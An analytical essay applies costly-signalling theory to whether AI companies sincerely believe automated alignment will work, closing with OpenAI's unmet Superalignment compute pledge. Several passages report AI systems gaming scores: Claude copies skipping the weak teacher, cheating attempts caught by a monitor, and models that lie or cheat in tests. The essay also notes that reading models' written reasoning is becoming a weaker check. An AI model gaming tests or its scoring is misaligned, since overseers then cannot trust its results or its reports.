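# Costly signals that could separate sincere from strategic optimism about automated alignment

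## What developers claim about automated alignment, and why their sincerity is hard to judge

Automated alignment is the use of AI systems to do the research that makes AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable AI, treat it as a large part of their plan for keeping later systems safe. They expect those systems to become more capable than the people who supervise them, admit that they do not yet know how to control such systems, and hope that AI will help them find out. Whether it can is a technical question, separate from whether the companies believe it can. Their statements alone are not enough to judge what they believe, because a company that makes the claim gains from being believed whether or not it is sincere.

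### Handing the research to AI

*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes alignment as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. That includes pursuing the goal a user sets and acting reasonably when instructions conflict or the situation is new. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of failure, in which an AI system asked to book cinema tickets hacks the ticketing system and takes seats that other people already hold.

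Developers mostly train such behaviour away by having people or other AI systems judge what a model does, then rewarding the model for what they approve of. This works only as long as the judges can tell good conduct from bad, which human judges will struggle to do once a system does things they cannot understand.

Much of the research on this problem is repetitive laboratory work, and an AI system can do some of it. For example, to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a researcher reads the literature, picks a training method, assembles examples, retrains the model, scores it on a test and starts again. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an experiment in which Claude ran this loop on its own for ten kinds of failure. On sycophancy, nearly all of Claude's proposals built on one published technique, which trains a model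 on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude refined this technique by adjusting the model's internal activity while the model wrote those answers, which produced cleaner training examples.

Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score Claude's methods closed. Across the ten failures, they closed between 26% and 96% of it. On deception, they closed an average of 85%, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison favors Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers could not revise their methods. A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

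*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) relies on public tests for these failures that happened to exist already. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) explains that the phrase "automated alignment" conflates running experiments, repairing particular systems, and the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's report, Claude ran the experiments and made the repairs. Cotton-Barratt counts designing tests as conceptual work, and thinks it is often the hardest part of what experimenters now do. So a developer can say in good faith that automated alignment is working and mean only the work that can be scored, while a listener takes the claim as a promise about all three kinds.

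### From Superalignment to 2026

OpenAI turned the idea into a company programme in July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company conceded that it had no way to steer a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human. It aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured. Jan Leike, who co-led the new team, said in an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the plan was to train the automated researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI said it would consider the problem solved only when its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community.

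By January 2026 Leike worked at Anthropic and was more hopeful than before. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argued that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly, because developers only need a model that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He argued that they can check such a model because its work is in their own field, and that the model can solve the rest of the problem if humans could have. He reported that Claude already wrote almost all the research code, but that his colleagues had spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which lack a clear measure of success, and had made little progress without really knowing why. He proposed working first on the parts of alignment that do have a clear measure, and elsewhere letting models try many things and filtering the results.

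Anthropic tested a version of this in April, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to let a weak model train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. After five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies of Claude had recovered 97%. Their best method produced no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a full-sized Claude model. Some copies also gamed the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher. Anthropic said the result did not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists.

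The August experiment partly addressed the objection about scale. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of its safety gap. The version Anthropic released after its normal alignment training reached 72%.

### What the companies say now

OpenAI's current position, published on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026), is much more guarded than its 2023 statement. The company says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and is now building a full AI researcher, partly because such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Its larger aim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. OpenAI says it does not know how to get all the way there safely and cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Its staff still set the research priorities,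 and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce.

In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, Pachocki urges automated alignment research and warns about the systems that would do it. He writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but has not prioritized this because it considers self-improvement and automated alignment research more urgent. His technical reason for automating alignment research is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models apply what they learned in training to new situations, and he doubts that people will find one soon without help from more powerful AI. Meanwhile, OpenAI's main check on its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work, is becoming less reliable. He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He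 hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, and wants mandatory safety standards that outside auditors or governments enforce.

Pachocki also says that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. That is a little harsh, since the argument is coherent if each generation of models adds more to safety than to danger. But whether it does is in dispute, and Pachocki allows that progress in alignment may fall behind.

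Anthropic's statements are just as divided. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one of the things they are least certain about is how alignment gets solved "or not" under full self-improvement. They say models might discover solutions that people have missed, but the rare faults of today's models might also compound as those models build the next ones. Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at the company, is more worried than Leike. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current models pretty well aligned but said he remained very worried about future ones. In September 2026, he said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

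Of the three companies, Google DeepMind claims the least for automated alignment. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect AI to take on more safety tasks if progress accelerates. But they say their approach is not primarily aimed at building an AI safety researcher, though others could adapt it for that purpose. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030* reported that the company contrasted this with OpenAI's strategy and saw automation as a supporting tool. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still point readers to the 2025 paper for their team's overall vision. The team has moved somewhat closer to the other two companies, though, because it now works on aligning near-future Gemini models in case those models drive AI research directly.

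### What a developer gains from being believed

Most safety measures require a company to give something up. Automated alignment is unusual because it requires capable research models, which the company already wants to build. If it works, building a better product faster also helps make AI safe, so it is very convenient for a developer to believe that it works, or to have others believe it.

The most direct gain for a developer from optimism about automated alignment is permission to continue development. In September 2026, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on the companies to pace development together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability (New York State Assembly, 2026). A company that convinced them automated alignment would work could reply that this progress is coming and depends on the models they want to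 slow. The federal government has needed less persuading to let development continue. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that same month that the United States cannot pause because China would not.

Developers' optimism may also be aimed at investors. Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement when it was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) pointed out. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites the analyst Michael Spencer, who saw the latest very large first investments in AI start-ups going to firms that work on self-improvement. None of these sources shows that confidence about alignment raised a company's share price, but investors in self-improving AI have an obvious interest in hearing that someone can control it. When Anthropic filed for its stock offering, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that its message to investors differed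 from its other rhetoric.

Optimism about automated alignment can also help companies hire. OpenAI used the Superalignment announcement to recruit machine learning experts, telling them that the problem was tractable and that they could make enormous contributions. Anthropic lists automated alignment research in a job advertisement, and the first post on OpenAI's alignment blog, *Hello World*, ends with a link to vacancies. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that the companies fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, which would make it harder to hire and keep talent. A credible safety plan helps prevent staff from seeing them that way.

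Lighter regulation is the motive with the most public evidence behind it. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI asked for minimal additional burdens on AI at roughly the capability level of the time, and opposed a patchwork of fifty state regimes. It also wrote that no one should deploy superintelligence without being able to align and control it, and it has since said that the law should make companies report their progress toward self-improvement. Anthropic, by Wiblin's account, circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. These episodes show companies seeking leeway on regulation in general, but they do not show anyone using optimism about automated alignment to get it.

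### The innocent explanation, and four kinds of speaker

All these motives would exist even if every optimist were honest. People who expect a method to work choose to work on it and join the companies that will pay for it, while those who expect it to fail go elsewhere or never apply. These companies end up full of sincere believers, and they would look the same from outside whether or not the method was any good.

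Some evidence suggests that this optimism is sincere. Leike says he was already optimistic in 2022, grew nervous enough to write an internal memo in 2025 when new models deceived and cheated in tests, and changed his mind again when later models improved. This is his own account, but it describes a belief that changed with results. Optimism has also grown among people with no AI company to promote. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough, and David Dalrymple of a British government research agency, who cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Their optimism is about alignment broadly, so it only indirectly supports optimism about automated alignment. Google DeepMind's parent company also has investors, recruits and regulators to satisfy,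 yet its safety team makes the weaker claim, so commercial interest alone cannot explain the differences between developers' claims.

None of this shows which kind of speaker is making the claim in a given case, and there are at least four kinds. A sincere optimist says that automated alignment will probably work and believes it. A strategic optimist says the same without believing it, because being believed is useful. A third kind has no considered view, such as an executive or press officer who repeats the company's plan and has never asked how likely it is to succeed. A fourth kind came to believe the claim because it was convenient, and would have found reasons for a different claim if their employer had needed one.

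People in this last group believe what they say. They would pass a lie detector and would probably accept the same bets as the sincere optimist. They are more likely to differ from the sincere optimist when bad results come in, because they need the belief and will find ways to keep it.

A large company employs all four. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay. That mix is probably normal for a corporate document. A company's "belief" therefore has to mean what the people who decide its budget and training runs believe, and a sincere researcher on the alignment team is not enough to show that the company is sincere.

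A developer can also be sincere and wrong, or cynically repeat a claim that turns out to be true. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, says that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. If he is right, sincere optimism makes no difference to the outcome. A reader who commented on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, with no independent researcher to notice it. A sincere programme could fail for this reason.

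Sincerity matters because outsiders cannot check most of the technical evidence and have to decide how much to trust the people who can. A company that privately doubted its own plan would know something that regulators, staff and the public do not.

In economics, a signal is anything a person says or does from which others infer something they cannot see directly, such as a belief or an intention. Cheap talk is a statement that places no extra burden on the speaker if it is false. A used-car dealer's claim that a car is reliable is cheap talk, because the dealer can say it as easily about a bad car as about a good one. A costly signal is an action or commitment that places a greater burden on a sender who lacks the belief or intention in question. A dealer's promise to pay for every repair in the next two years is a costly signal, because it costs little on a good car and a great deal on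 a bad one. A lavish showroom is expensive but doesn't qualify, because it costs the same whatever the dealer thinks of the cars.

By that test, most of the statements that companies make about automated alignment are cheap talk. Cheap talk can be true, and it can be candid, as Pachocki's essay appears to be, but it doesn't help a listener tell sincere speakers from strategic ones. Leike mentions an informal poll in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI research tools. Their answers would have been a costly signal of how useful they find the tools only if they had actually given up the posts.

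## When a commitment reveals what its maker believes

Economists first worked out the theory of costly signals for job applicants. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot see how productive applicants will be, when all of them have reason to say they are good. He showed that a qualification can separate strong applicants from weak ones, even if it teaches nothing useful, if weak applicants find it harder to get.

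### Spence's job applicants

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A quantity y of education costs the weaker workers y, counting time and effort as well as money, and costs the stronger ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Since reaching the threshold raises a worker's wage by 1, weaker workers won't do it if y* is above 1, and stronger workers will as long as y*/2 is below 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. Economists call this a separating outcome, meaning that an observer can tell the two groups apart by how they act.

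The total burden of a commitment matters less than how much that burden differs between sincere and strategic companies. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) states that acting must leave one type better off and the other worse off. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) derives the minimum condition, which is that the weaker type must lose at least as much by imitating the stronger type as it would gain by passing for it. It also finds that AI assistance changes the burden of imitation and can lead both types to send the same signal. By that logic, a long and polished safety report reveals less about a company now that AI can write most of it.

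When both kinds of sender act alike, which is called pooling, the action doesn't show which kind a sender is, but it can still be costly. Suppose half of Spence's workers are weak, and the employer assumes that anyone below the education threshold is weak and anyone who reaches it is average. The wage for reaching the threshold is then 1.5, and as long as the threshold is under half a unit, everyone bears the cost of the education and the employer learns nothing from it. Spence points out that this can happen even when education costs both groups the same and so could never have sorted them.

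Two more of his remarks apply to AI developers. If education is valuable enough in itself, everyone gets it and it stops working as a signal. Building capable research models has the same problem, because a developer with no faith in automated alignment would still build them to sell. A signal also has to be available at the right level of difficulty. If education came only in blocks of one unit or three, one unit would be too easy to deter weaker candidates, and three would be too much for anyone. Developers may face a similar gap between a blog post, which anyone can write, and a halt to training, which few would accept.

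### What free statements can still convey

Cheap talk can convey information. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that the sender reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in, and that the reports are more informative when the two want similar things.

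A numerical example shows why. Suppose a developer's private probability that automated alignment will work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the developer always wants the public to act as though the figure were 10 points higher than it is. Exact reports are useless, because the developer would inflate them and the public would discount them. Two vague messages can still be credible, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which the public reads as 15% and 65%, the midpoints of the two ranges. A developer whose true figure is 30% wants the public to think 40%, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Below 30% a developer does better with the lower message, and above 30% with the higher one. If the developer wanted to inflate the figure by 25 points or more, even these two messages would not be credible.

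According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender who shares the receiver's interests can reveal everything, while one with directly opposed interests can reveal nothing. Developers are somewhere in between, because they share the receiver's interest in avoiding a catastrophe but also want permission to continue. "We are optimistic" therefore probably conveys about as much as "we think the chance of success is above 30%".

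Some statements are also harder to fake than others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. A blog post about a safety plan is close to cheap talk, while a test result that outsiders can reproduce is close to verifiable disclosure.

An admission against interest is a statement that would hurt the speaker if people believed it. It can be credible without any penalty for lying, because someone speaking only for gain would have kept quiet. Examples include Pachocki's remark that no lab has solved alignment and Hubinger's that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence. Both are good evidence that the speaker will say unwelcome things, which makes his hopeful statements more believable. But they are evidence of doubt, so they cannot show that anyone is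 confident in automated alignment. Some apparent admissions may also serve the speaker's interest. A warning about how powerful a product is can advertise it, and a call for regulation can hurt smaller rivals more than the company making the call.

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) studies how AI developers convey that their work benefits society. Rosenstock notes that a statement of ethics may honestly report what the staff who wrote it intend and still be useless as a guide to what the company will do, and recommends looking for signals that are hard to send unless they are true. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot copy it. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, which harmless frogs copy. A page of AI principles is like the frogs' colours, while a training method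 that outsiders can rerun is closer to the gazelle's leap. Rosenstock argues that the sender's incentives are the same whether a signal is hard to fake or merely expensive to fake.

### Paying now and paying later

International relations has the most developed account of how a sender can make a signal costly. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares two ways for a leader to make a threat credible. The leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilising troops, or tie their own hands by making a public threat that voters will punish them for abandoning. In his model leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

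Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating signalling from commitment, which scholars had often confused. A sunk cost can only reveal what the sender already wants. Tying hands also changes what the sender will want later, because backing down would then bring a penalty. If that penalty is large enough, tying hands can restrain even an insincere developer.

Fearon found it puzzling that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his model does not hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005) suggests one reason in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*. Mobilising troops costs money whatever happens, but it also improves the odds of winning a war, and when one action has both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Much of what developers do for safety is similar. A team that makes models follow instructions more reliably costs money but also improves the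 product.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Quek noted that Fearon's two methods differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the sender's later actions change it. Those two distinctions allow four combinations, so Quek added the missing two, installment costs and reducible costs. The sender incurs installment costs later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base abroad. It incurs reducible costs immediately, but can recover some of them by carrying out the threat or promise. In Quek's example, a country pays for bomb shelters immediately and recovers some of their value if it goes to war. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI.

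| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | CSET's examples from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Large investments in testing facilities; licensing requirements |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
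| Reducible costs | Now | Yes: the sender can offset part of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

In Quek's experiments, sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured what audiences believed, and audiences can be wrong. Quek also warns that a sender may be able to stop paying installments, in which case the promise to pay needs its own penalty. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power had this weakness, because it included no penalty for failing to deliver.

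CSET's categories describe how a sender incurs a cost, but not whether the cost would be higher for an insincere sender. When every sender incurs the cost up front, it often wouldn't be. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use overwhelmingly powerful AI to destroy them. An aggressive government would gain more from that reassurance than a restrained one, because it would both avoid a preventive attack and keep the chance to strike later. It would therefore accept any sunk or installment cost that a restrained government would accept.

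Suppose the signal is a safety institute that costs $1 billion, and that a sincere and a strategic developer would each gain $5 billion from being believed. Both would build it, and neither would if it cost $6 billion. No price would lead only the sincere developer to build unless it gained more from being believed, and there is no obvious reason it should. The strategic developer may gain more, because it does not expect its results to persuade anyone later.

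Patell and Guest make a related point about spending on getting AI models to follow written rules. Governments and developers both want that technical problem solved anyway, so how much the spending reveals depends on how much they would have spent by default. A budget for automated alignment is hard to interpret for the same reason.

### The penalty that only a believer would accept

A conditional commitment gets around this difficulty because the bill depends on how things turn out. It is a promise to pay a stated price or take a stated step if a named event does or does not happen. Consider a developer that promises to pay a penalty C unless its AI systems reach some alignment milestone by a fixed date. Let p be its private probability of reaching the milestone, so its chance of missing is 1 − p. Let q be the chance that, after a miss, someone actually makes it pay. The bill it expects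 is then q(1 − p)C. If B is its gain from being believed, and it cares only about the average outcome, it signs when

B > q(1 − p)C.

Rearranging this gives the largest penalty that the developer will accept, B divided by q(1 − p). This limit rises with the developer's confidence. A penalty between two developers' limits separates them, because only the more confident one will accept it.

Suppose a sincere optimist puts its chance of success at 80%, and a strategic optimist that makes the same public claims privately puts its chance at 30%. Each gains B by making the commitment and is certain to face a penalty C if it fails. The sincere developer's expected penalty is 0.2C, so it will accept any penalty up to 5B. The strategic developer's expected penalty is 0.7C, so it will refuse once C exceeds about 1.4B. Only the sincere developer will accept a penalty between those two amounts.

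| Case | Strategic developer signs up to | Sincere developer signs up to |
|---|---|---|
| p is 0.3 or 0.8, penalty certain (q = 1) | about 1.4B | 5B |
| p is 0.3 or 0.8, penalty unlikely (q = 0.25) | about 5.7B | 20B |
| Easy milestone: p is 0.95 or 0.99, penalty certain | 20B | 100B |

Weak enforcement can make a signal look more reliable than it is. A penalty of 3B seems to be safely inside the separating range because, if enforcement is certain, the strategic developer expects to lose 2.1B and refuses to sign. If there is only a one-in-four chance that anyone collects, it expects to lose about 0.5B and signs. An observer who assumed full enforcement would then mistake it for a sincere optimist.

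When a milestone is so easy that both developers are nearly sure to reach it, neither expects to pay much, so only an enormous penalty can separate them. Suppose that public belief in the safety plan adds 1% to the value of a company worth $1 trillion, so that B is $10 billion. If enforcement is certain, the penalty would have to exceed about $14 billion for the harder milestone and $200 billion for the easy one. Few companies could pay $200 billion or would promise to.

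The calculation assumes that both developers gain the same amount, B. If the strategic developer gains more, its limit rises and the separating range narrows. In this example, the range disappears once the strategic developer gains 3.5 times as much as the sincere one, because it is 3.5 times as likely to miss the milestone. A conditional penalty can therefore still separate the two when the strategic developer gains somewhat more, whereas a sunk cost fails as soon as the strategic developer gains as much as the sincere one.

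An observer can also infer how confident a developer is from its decision to sign. Signing implies that p is greater than 1 − B/(qC), so a developer that accepts a penalty of 3B, certain to be imposed if it fails, must think its chance of success is better than two in three. Outsiders have to estimate B and q, and will often get them wrong, so they get only a rough lower limit on the developer's confidence, though this is still more than a press release provides.

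### Bets and bonds

Even a sincere developer refuses a plain penalty that is too large, because it could lose money and has no chance of winning any. A bet removes this limit by paying the developer if it succeeds. Suppose the developer stakes C at even odds on reaching its milestone, and that the loser always pays. If B is the gain from being believed and p is the probability the developer assigns to success, the bet is worth B + (2p − 1)C on average. For the developer at 80%, this is B + 0.6C, which is positive however large the stake. For the developer at 30%, it is B − 0.4C, which is negative once C exceeds 2.5B. Any stake above 2.5B therefore separates the two, as long as the sincere developer can afford to lose it.

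Such a bet needs someone to take the other side, though, and someone other than the developer to judge who won. A personal bet by an executive would be better evidence of what that executive believes, but the stake would have to be large enough to hurt. Losing a few thousand dollars would matter little to someone whose company shares are worth millions.

A forfeitable bond improves enforcement. The developer places money in escrow with an independent third party and gets the money back only if the developer meets the stated condition. Nobody has to sue the developer or shame it into paying, so q is close to 1. In Quek's terms, the deposit is a reducible cost. Patell and Guest consider escrow one of the more promising options for governments, but they find three difficulties with it.

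One problem is deciding when to return the deposit, since a sender can behave well until it gets the money back and then break its word. This is less of a problem for a dated milestone than for a promise to remain careful indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest depositing something the sender can keep using, such as AI chips housed in a jurisdiction it does not control. The sender would run the chips remotely and lose them if it broke the promise.

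The size of the deposit is harder to settle, because powerful AI could make its owner so rich that a sum that looks huge today would seem trivial by the time it mattered. Patell and Guest propose deposits that grow over time or, more speculatively, deposits of things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. They also worry that a government strong enough to break its promise could take the deposit back by force. A company is more likely to use lawyers and lobbyists to try to recover it.

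Bonds and penalties also help when a company's leaders change. Patell and Guest point out that in standard signalling models a sender's type is fixed, while real governments change their personnel and aims. A chief executive's sincere belief in 2026 is little evidence about a successor in 2029, but money in escrow gives the successor a reason to keep the promise.

### Confidence, caution and readiness to stop

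Spence observed that the cost of a signal can depend on one ability and not another, so a qualification may sort applicants for some jobs but be useless for others. A developer's commitment might likewise reveal that it believes automated alignment will work, that it puts safety ahead of other goals, or that it will stop if the work fails. Any of these can be true without the others. A developer sure that automated alignment will succeed may spend little on other safety research because it expects not to need it, while another may spend heavily on safety because it fears that automated alignment will fail.

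A pause is evidence of caution and, if anything, slight evidence against optimism, because a developer that expects alignment research to keep up with its models has less reason to stop than one with doubts. Anthropic decided early on to hold Claude back until another company had released a similarly capable product, and CSET counted this as a costly signal in a case study on language models. Waiting was a sacrifice and suggests restraint, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic thought AI could do alignment research.

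A promise to stop if a named milestone is missed is more informative than a pause alone. An optimist expects to reach the milestone and so expects to lose little by promising, while a doubter expects to have to stop. A developer that makes this promise reveals both confidence and readiness to stop, provided outsiders can enforce it. An escape clause, which lets a developer suspend its commitment, for instance when a rival does not match it, weakens the evidence for both and lowers q in the formula.

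### Self-deceived signers and honest refusers

A developer that has talked itself into optimism has a high p, so it passes the test. Rosenstock says that outsiders cannot detect intentions, and a bond does not change that. But a bond can reveal the probability on which a company is willing to risk money, however the company arrived at it. That is still useful to a regulator, because it rules out a company that privately expects to fail.

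Repeating the test helps to catch self-deception. Suppose a developer thinks its method is probably sound. It expects to hit the milestone 90% of the time if the method is sound and 20% of the time if it is not, which gives 80% overall. If it then misses, by ordinary probability theory it should lower its estimate for a second, similar milestone to 50%. The largest penalty it should accept, if enforcement is certain, falls from 5B to 2B, so if it signed at 3B the first time, it should now refuse the same terms. If it signs again on those terms, outsiders can ask whether it has learned something they haven't or is protecting its belief.

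Refusal is harder to interpret, because a sincere developer can have good reasons for it. The formula assumes a company that cares only about averages. A company that fears a large loss might give it twice the weight, and then even the developer at 80% would refuse any certain penalty above 2.5B. Competition can also lead a sincere developer to refuse. Rosenstock relays an argument by Askell and colleagues that when responsible development costs more, even well-meaning developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by cutting corners whatever the others do. Developers have used a version of this argument to defend dropping promises to pause. Brundage accepts in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that proving good intentions may mean giving up more flexibility than some parties can tolerate.

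A refusal should change an observer's estimate of a developer's sincerity less than a signature does. Suppose strategic developers always refuse a given bond and 40% of sincere ones refuse it too. Someone who started at even odds should put the chance of sincerity at about 29% after a refusal and 100% after a signature. Well-designed terms can remove some of the reasons a sincere developer might refuse. A financial penalty does not give rivals a lead in training, as a pause does, and it could take effect only once rivals have signed. If a developer refused even those terms, competition would be a weak explanation.

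If nobody has asked a developer for a commitment, the lack of one is almost no evidence of what the developer believes. Spence's model includes outcomes in which no worker gets an education because employers' expectations make it a bad investment, so employers never see evidence that would change those expectations. Developers may have offered few bonds on automated alignment because no regulator or investor has given them enough reason to.

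### Five questions for any commitment

The theory suggests five questions to ask when a developer makes a commitment.

1. Does it define success? It should name an outcome, a date and a judge. Under self-grading, where the developer sets the goal, measures the result and announces the verdict, every milestone is an easy one. Even an outside measure can go wrong once rewards depend on it. Rosenstock cites the colonial bounty on dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

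2. Is it dearer for the insincere? A large budget is not enough, because a strategic developer may be just as willing to pay it. The cost has to be higher for a developer that privately expects to fail.

3. Can outsiders observe it? Brundage notes that the evidence needed to prove good conduct may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. Weapons inspectors have dealt with similar problems at nuclear and chemical sites, and he suggests that neutral auditors could vouch for a developer's claims without publishing everything behind them.

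4. Is it hard to revoke? A company can edit a policy on its own website in an afternoon, but it cannot withdraw money from escrow without the consent of whoever holds it.

5. Does it concern automated alignment in particular? A developer can show real care about safety through security spending or a delayed release and still doubt that AI will ever do the research. To count as evidence of optimism about automated alignment, a commitment has to cost the developer more if automated alignment fails.

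## Compute promised to safety research and compute delivered

Compute, the processing power of AI chips, is scarce at every large AI developer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. While a chip is running alignment research, it can't serve customers or train new products. A promise of compute therefore looks like a good candidate for a costly signal. OpenAI made the best-known such promise in July 2023, when it launched its Superalignment team.

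### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in the same announcement. It first said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, it dedicated the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. This wording suggests a budget for a research problem that several teams would share.

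Under both wordings, the 20% is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company did not explain whether "secured" included chips on order, how it would spread the compute over the four years, or who would check. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He did not specify what the 20% was a share of, so readers could easily think OpenAI had promised a fifth of all the compute it would ever have.

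### What the team received

Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never delivered. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told him that OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter and gave the team far less than the promised 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

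One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. All the sources agreed that the team never got close to 20% of the July 2023 stock. The team published one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of compute kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

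The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the one person with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. The timing matters for judging sincerity, because a company that meant its promise and then lost the promise's main defender is different from one that never began delivering the compute.

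Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more precise figure in the New Yorker in April 2026, in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1–2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of that compute was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers thought OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

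If Murati did say that, at least one of the executives who divided up the compute had not believed in the pledge. It would still be unclear what Altman and Sutskever believed when they announced it. They may have made the pledge without asking the people who would have to find the chips. Either way, OpenAI benefited early. Leike told the magazine that the initiative was "a pretty effective retention tool".

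Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may also have talked to The New Yorker, so the two reports' sources can't be counted as ten independent witnesses. But Leike complained publicly about compute when he resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. After Leike and Sutskever left, the company disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members, which it described as folding them into its wider research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in the change but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

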